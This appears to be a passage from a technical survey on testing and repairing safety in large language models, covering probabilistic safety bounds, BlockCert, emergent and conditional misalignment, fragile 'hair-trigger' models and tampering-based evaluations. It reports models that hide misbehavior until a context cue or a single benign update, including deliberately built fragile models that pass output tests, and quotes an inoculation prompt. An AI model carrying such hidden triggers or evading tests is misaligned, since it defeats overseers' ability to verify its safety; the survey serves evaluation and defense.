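A tester can also combine BEAVER with random sampling of prompts. Applying the Clopper–Pearson method to the counts in the privacy task shows, with 95% confidence, that every model is risky on at least 42% of prompts in the distribution sampled. Someone repairing a model could apply the same method to the number of prompts on which it is provably safe.

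### Searching only for harmful answers

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, published in July, focus on very rare failures. Their method also searches a tree of possible answers, but it favors those that seem to be heading toward harm:

1. It collects 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model and calculates the difference between the average internal signals for the two groups.
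2. It gives each partial answer a score that is higher if the answer is likely and if its internal signals point in the harmful direction.
3. It extends the answer with the highest score by its 10 or 20 most likely next tokens.
4. When the oracle flags a partial answer as harmful, the method adds that answer's probability to a running total and stops extending it.

The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. The harmful direction only guides the search, so an error in it makes the bound weaker but not wrong. The method assumes that a harmful partial answer stays harmful however it continues. This assumption can fail with a crude oracle. In one experiment, the oracle flagged any answer that named one of three software packages. One flagged answer contained a long warning that breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi is illegal, followed by a mention of a general networking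 tool.

The experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion weights and about 1,000 generated tokens per test. For the question "What are the best ways to rob a bank?", the lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.2 3B ranged from about 6 in 10 billion to 1.3 in a million, depending on the sampling settings. Random sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers, which gave upper bounds of 9% to 12%. Across all experiments, the lower bounds ranged from zero to about one in a million and the upper bounds from 4% to 28%, so the true probability could be almost anywhere in between. The highest upper bounds came from only about a dozen sampled answers, and more sampling would lower them.

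Wadhwa and colleagues compared their own version of this method with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On toxicity, their version certified 6 prompts as risky for one model and 20 for another, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. Their version certified none as safe because it provides no upper bound on harm. The comparison tested whether failures were more common than 10%, which favors BEAVER because Nazeri and colleagues designed their method to find rare failures.

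Even a tiny lower bound is useful to a repairer, because it proves that the repair is incomplete and comes with an example of the failure. The repairer can add that example to the repair set and try again, much as in counterexample-guided repair.

### BlockCert's limits on how far outputs move

A repairer may also want to know how much an edit has changed the model overall. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, addresses this by measuring the change in each transformer block and combining the measurements. If block $i$ changes its output by at most $\varepsilon_i$, and no later block $j$ magnifies a difference by more than a factor $L_j$, then the original model $F$ and the changed model $F'$ satisfy

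$$\|F'(x) - F(x)\| \le \sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j > i} L_j$$

The proof checker Lean has confirmed this theorem. For three blocks with a change of 0.01 in each, the limit is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07 with a factor of 2, and about 100 million with a factor of 100,000.

Real factors look more like the second case. For five of the 22 blocks in TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights, the calculated limits on $L$ ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. The resulting limit on the whole model is many orders of magnitude above 2.13, the largest difference Andric observed. Those factors may greatly overstate what the blocks do in practice, but nobody has proved smaller ones.

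The values of $\varepsilon_i$ are measured on ten test prompts with 251 tokens in total, not proved. Andric describes the certificates as evidence for the traced prompts only. They are useful in practice because each one identifies the exact files and settings, so anyone can repeat the measurement.

In one experiment, TinyLlama refused none of 12 harmful requests, according to a simple search for refusal phrases. Reducing the output of one feed-forward block to a third of its normal size raised this to 3 of 12, with no errors on 12 harmless requests. On these prompts, the edit changed the block's output by at most 4.26 and the final internal signal by at most 42.23. Uddin and colleagues point out that a large change can leave an unwanted skill intact and a small one can damage a skill that should stay, so these two measurements don't show whether the edit made the model safer.

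A tight limit on how far the logits can move would still help with preservation. If no logit can move by more than half the gap between the top two, the top token can't change. BlockCert's proven limits are far too loose for this, so for now a repairer has to measure the logits directly on each preserved prompt.

### What each method guarantees

The table lists the largest model in each method's experiments. Random testing needs only the model's answers, so its guarantee doesn't depend on size.

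| Method | Guarantee | Inputs covered | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Upper bound on the failure rate, with a stated confidence | A chosen distribution of prompts | Any size |
| Importance sampling | None, only an estimate of how often answers are harmful | One prompt at a time | 14 billion weights |
| Certified edits, exact solver | Proof that a skill is absent or preserved | Every input in a region, including all short token sequences | 8 units wide, two attention heads |
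| Certified edits, bound propagation | Proof that a skill is absent or preserved | Tiny disturbances of the embeddings | 64 units wide, two layers |
| BEAVER | Upper and lower bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer | One prompt at a time, with answers of up to 32 tokens | 70 billion weights |
| Guided search for harmful answers | Lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer | One prompt at a time, with answers of up to 128 tokens | 14 billion weights |
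| BlockCert | Measured size of the change, with no proof for other inputs | The prompts in the test | 3 billion weights |

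## Failures that remain after a repair passes its tests

A repaired model can pass its safety tests and still be unsafe. It may misbehave only in contexts that the tests leave out, or only after someone updates its weights again. Researchers have found hidden, context-dependent misbehavior after quite ordinary training. In the most extreme cases of misbehavior returning after an update, researchers created the effect deliberately.

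### Emergent misalignment and its quick suppression

Much of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. Afterwards it sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This fault differs from lost refusals because the questions are often innocent, but the obvious repair for both is a brief round of training on good examples.

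That repair seemed to work extremely well. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, retrained a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code. They tested it on 44 prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After 35 updates, each on four examples of secure code, only 0.1% of answers were misaligned, which came down to a single ambiguous case. The same number of updates on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, left 0.5%. (*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that such fast recoveries may partly reflect superficial features of the training data.)

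The repair appeared incomplete. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original levels after 180 updates, and the model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated topic may mainly suppress the broad misbehavior without reversing the original fine-tuning.

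### The same questions in a coding context

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this kind of repair more severely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless conversations with answers written by GPT-4.1. They repeated each run with three random seeds and asked every model eight questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each. They then repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

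After 10,000 harmless conversations, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because the misbehavior appears only when the prompt contains a cue from the training data.

A rate of 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different set of harmless conversations. Other coding cues also produced it, including a note that the user is a Python programmer. The original GPT-4o is a limited control because it doesn't show whether training on any code would have the same effect. A related experiment with GPT-4.1 suggests it wouldn't. Models trained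 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned preparing class materials, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero.

Training on harmless data after the insecure code still helped a lot. Dubiński and colleagues also tried mixing the insecure code into the harmless data, and those models looked just as safe on plain questions. But when given a coding prompt, models trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

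These results don't contradict OpenAI's. The 44 prompts tested for misbehavior in ordinary conversation, where almost none remained. They included no coding tasks, so they would have missed a fault tied to code. The coding prompt could reveal that fault, but the researchers knew to use it only because they knew what the model had been trained on. Neither study tried a coding cue on a model retrained on secure code. That repair might work better than retraining on harmless conversation, because its examples pair coding with good behavior.

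### Why the repair data should include the context

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. If every example of bad security advice mentions a security problem, and none of the safety examples does, the model can lower its training loss by misbehaving whenever security comes up. More safety examples of the same kind don't correct this, because they never show a good answer in a security context.

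To test the explanation, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice in three fields and added safety examples equal to 20% of the data. In some runs, half of the safety examples were copies of the other half with an extra sentence about the user's situation. The table shows the share of answers that were misaligned when a general question came after a sentence about the relevant field.

| Safety examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
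|---|---|---|---|
| Generic examples only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half are plain copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half are copies with everyday context | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half are copies with context from the bad data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Without the cue, generic examples had already reduced misalignment to between 1.9% and 5.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the problem. The copies with everyday context produced much of the improvement, which is encouraging for someone who doesn't have the tampering data. But all the models still gave bad advice over 90% of the time when asked about their own field. Mai and Kaczér wanted to preserve that narrow skill, which a repairer would want to remove. They also added the safety examples during the harmful training, so we don't yet know whether the same examples work as well afterwards.

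### Choosing prompts that might bring the misbehavior back

The cue that triggers a remaining failure can be hard to guess. Some evidence comes from inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every bad training example. The model tends to link the bad behavior to the instruction and behave better without it. But other instructions can bring the behavior back, including some with the opposite meaning. One model trained this way on insecure code misbehaved when told "You write secure code".

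Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict which instructions will bring the misbehavior back. For each instruction, they recorded the model's hidden state just before it began to answer and measured its cosine similarity to the average hidden state on the bad training examples. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misbehavior, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51.

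A repairer with some of the tampering data could therefore rank thousands of candidate prompts by how closely the model's internal signals match those on the tampering data, and test the closest matches first. The study covers only two Qwen models and doesn't show that the similar signals cause the misbehavior. A repairer without the tampering data has to guess which contexts trigger the misbehavior, and those guesses should include tasks as well as topics. Dubiński and colleagues cite an earlier study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which safety training removed all misalignment in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in tests where the model acted as an agent.

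### Alignment that one update can break

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* concerns a model that would pass even a perfect set of prompts. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, start with a set $O$ of forbidden pairs, each a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$ that the model must not give. A model with weights $\theta$ is statically aligned if

$$f_\theta(x) \ne y \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in O$$

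It is robustly aligned with respect to a dataset $V$ if it also avoids every forbidden answer after one training update on $V$, whatever the step size $\alpha$:

$$f_{\theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta; V)}(x) \ne y \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in O \text{ and every } \alpha \ge 0$$

Proofs show that static alignment doesn't imply robust alignment, and that no test of a model's outputs can establish robust alignment, even with unlimited prompts. The theorem on finite testing in the previous section relies on gaps between the test points. This second result doesn't, because the safe and unsafe networks give identical outputs for every input.

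Large networks are overparameterized, meaning that they have more weights than necessary, so many different settings of the weights compute the same function. A training update can affect two such networks very differently because it depends on the weights themselves.

Two networks that behave identically can respond differently to the same training. Suppose a network with two weights outputs $w_2 w_1 x$. The weights $w_1 = 1, w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 = 10, w_2 = 0.1$ give the same output for every input. Now train both networks for one gradient step on an example where the input is 1 and the output should be 0.9, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. In the first network, both weights become 0.99, so its output for an input of 1 drops from 1 to about 0.98. In the second network, $w_1$ becomes 9.999 and $w_2$ becomes 0, so its output becomes 0 for every input.

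The proof uses the same idea with matrices. If two layers compute $W_2 W_1 x$, any invertible matrix $A$ gives an equivalent pair:

$$W_1' = A W_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 A^{-1}, \qquad W_2' W_1' x = W_2 W_1 x$$

After an update on a harmless example $v$, part of the change in the output for a forbidden prompt $x_0$ is proportional to $(W_1 v)^\top A^\top A\,(W_1 x_0)$. Since $A$ has no effect on the current outputs, someone can choose it to create a strong link between two unrelated inputs. A wider hidden layer gives more freedom to choose $A$, and Bakman and colleagues prove that the number of forbidden answers someone can hide in a network may grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

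### One update on 32 harmless examples

In their experiments, Bakman and colleagues used ordinary language models and a different construction. They trained "fragile" versions of two chat models to behave safely at first but misbehave after a single update on 32 harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. They then updated the original and fragile models once on various harmless data. The table shows the share of safe answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench.

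| Data for the single update | Llama-3.2-3B | Fragile Llama | Mistral-7B | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| The same 32 examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| Dolly, another instruction dataset | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| School math problems | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

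Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original. Both fragile models also recovered hidden knowledge. They scored 0 on a set of facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then the maximum of 1 after an update on the same 32 examples.

The fault doesn't appear under every update. The math problems barely exposed it, so a tester who tried only those would have passed both fragile models. The result also depended on step size. When the researchers used steps a tenth as large for both training and testing, they failed to produce a model that was safe before the update and unsafe after it.

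### What the theorem does not show

The theorem proves that for any given dataset there is a network that an update on that dataset would break, but the same network might be stable under an update on other data. Bakman and colleagues call it an open question whether ordinary training produces such fragile networks, and in their experiments the original models changed little after one update.

The impossibility result applies only to tests of outputs. Someone who has the weights can run the update on a copy and test the result. The definition of robust alignment is also very strict, because it allows update steps of any size. At ten times the usual step size, a single update broke even the original Mistral so badly that the researchers reported no scores for it.

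An extreme hair trigger is therefore mainly a concern when a model comes from someone with a reason to plant one. Slower failures are more common. As described earlier, fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions undid much of one model's safety training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocks certain internal features during fine-tuning. This suppressed emergent misalignment at first, but the misalignment returned as fine-tuning continued. The model had learned the same behavior in another way, without anyone planting anything in it.

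### Restoring safety and resisting the next tampering

Restoring a model's safety behavior doesn't make the model harder to tamper with. A perfect realignment returns it to the behavior of the reference model, and for many chat models, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples is enough to undo its safety behavior again. Resistance to tampering needs its own methods and tests.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, an early defense that trains a model against simulated tampering so that later fine-tuning is less effective. In its developers' tests, TAR resisted many attacks, usually of 500 updates each, but was less reliable against LoRA and similar methods. According to Hossain and colleagues, papers on such defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful updates, but later outside tests found that the best defenses withstood several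 hundred.

Someone who repairs a model for a private service may not need this resistance, because customers can't change the weights. It matters much more for a model that will be released for download or offered for fine-tuning.

### Tampering as a test

Evaluators can also use controlled tampering to test a repair. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) test language models under harsher conditions than those expected in use. A search for bad prompts shows only that a model is at least as unsafe as the worst answer found. Changing the weights or internal signals of a test copy is a more severe test, and it may reveal unsafe behavior that the search missed but a better prompt would have produced.

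"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. Each version was subjected to five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering to measure how much of the knowledge returned. In 64 of the 65, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. It also recovered at least as much as an unpublished prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute in 60 of the 65. Tampering therefore usually, but not always, did not underestimate what an unknown prompt attack could recover.

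It also showed that the unlearning had removed little. A model unlearned with one of the better methods answered 24% of the biology questions correctly, close to guessing. The best prompt attack raised this to 38% and the best tampering to 71%, compared with 70% for the original model. The fine-tuning probably exposed old facts rather than teaching new ones, because a single update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. The versions trained with TAR resisted most of the fine-tuning but could barely write fluent text.

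The evidence is weaker for lost refusals. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine publicly available versions of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning was again generally more effective than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish how well the results of one predict the results of the other.

Tampering with a model's internal signals can be more informative about how a repair works. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found directions in a Qwen model that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Adding these directions to the unmodified model's signals caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers. Nadaf then edited the weights to remove the directions and measured how strongly they had to be added back before the model misbehaved. The required strength was the same as without the edit, so the edit had achieved very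 little.

An ordinary model also misbehaves under this treatment and after harmful fine-tuning, so a repaired model can't reasonably be expected to withstand either. It is more useful to test whether the repaired model can be made to misbehave more easily than the reference model.

### Four measurements for a repaired model

A repaired model may still misbehave on prompts that resemble the tampering data. A tester can check for this by asking the usual safety questions in the suspected context. For example, if someone tampered with the model using letters about rented property, the tester could write unrelated harmful requests as letters to a landlord. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) also tests generic system prompts, paraphrases of the training prompt and indirect references to a persona. The tester should give the reference model the same prompts, because some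 cues make any model misbehave. If a cue causes misbehavior in 0.41% of answers, the tester needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of detecting it, so testing 100 possible cues equally well would take about 73,000 answers.

**Behavior after a small harmless update.** The tester updates copies of the repaired model and the reference model on the same data and compares the changes in the rate of harmful answers $r$:

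$$D = \big[r(\theta'_{+}) - r(\theta')\big] - \big[r(\theta^{\text{ref}}_{+}) - r(\theta^{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Here $\theta'$ is the repaired weights, $\theta^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference weights, and a plus sign marks weights after the update. For the fragile Llama and the first update in the table above, $D$ is 86.7 percentage points. The tester should try several datasets and step sizes, and above all the update the owner plans to make next. *SPQR* (2025) applies a similar test to image generators.

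A repaired model can be tested by attacking it again and counting the harmful examples or updates needed to push its rate of harmful answers above a chosen level while it remains useful. If the repaired model breaks after 2 updates and the reference model after 20, the repair has probably left much of the damage in place. The count is only an upper limit on the minimum needed, because a better attack might need fewer.

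A tester can measure a repaired model's distance from the reference model by comparing predictions, internal signals or weights, and these measures may disagree. In the two-weight example, the networks make identical predictions although their weights are about 9 units apart. A small weight difference can also accompany a large difference in behavior. In three misaligned models, Nadaf found that only 0.3% of the total weight change was linked to the reckless persona. Comparing internal signals may detect problems earliest. Wang and colleagues found that a feature associated with toxic characters became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

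| Measurement | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resembling the tampering data | That a particular context brings the misbehavior back, and how often | That no other context does |
| A small harmless update | That the repair fails under a particular update | That it will survive other data, larger steps or longer training |
| The cost of breaking the model again | That the model is no harder to break than a certain amount of effort | That the model is safe now, or that no cheaper attack exists |
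| Distance from the reference model | That the repair has left or caused differences, even where safety scores agree | That a difference is harmful, or that matching predictions will still match after an update |

Testing prompts in the suspected context requires no access to the weights, so anyone repairing a model can start there. The update test is worth adding if the owner plans further training or if the model came from a stranger. Measuring how hard the model is to break takes the most work and is mainly useful before releasing the weights. Without a reference model, the distance can't be measured, and the update and tampering tests have no baseline. An untampered model of the same family and size can stand in, but some of the differences will then be unrelated to the repair.
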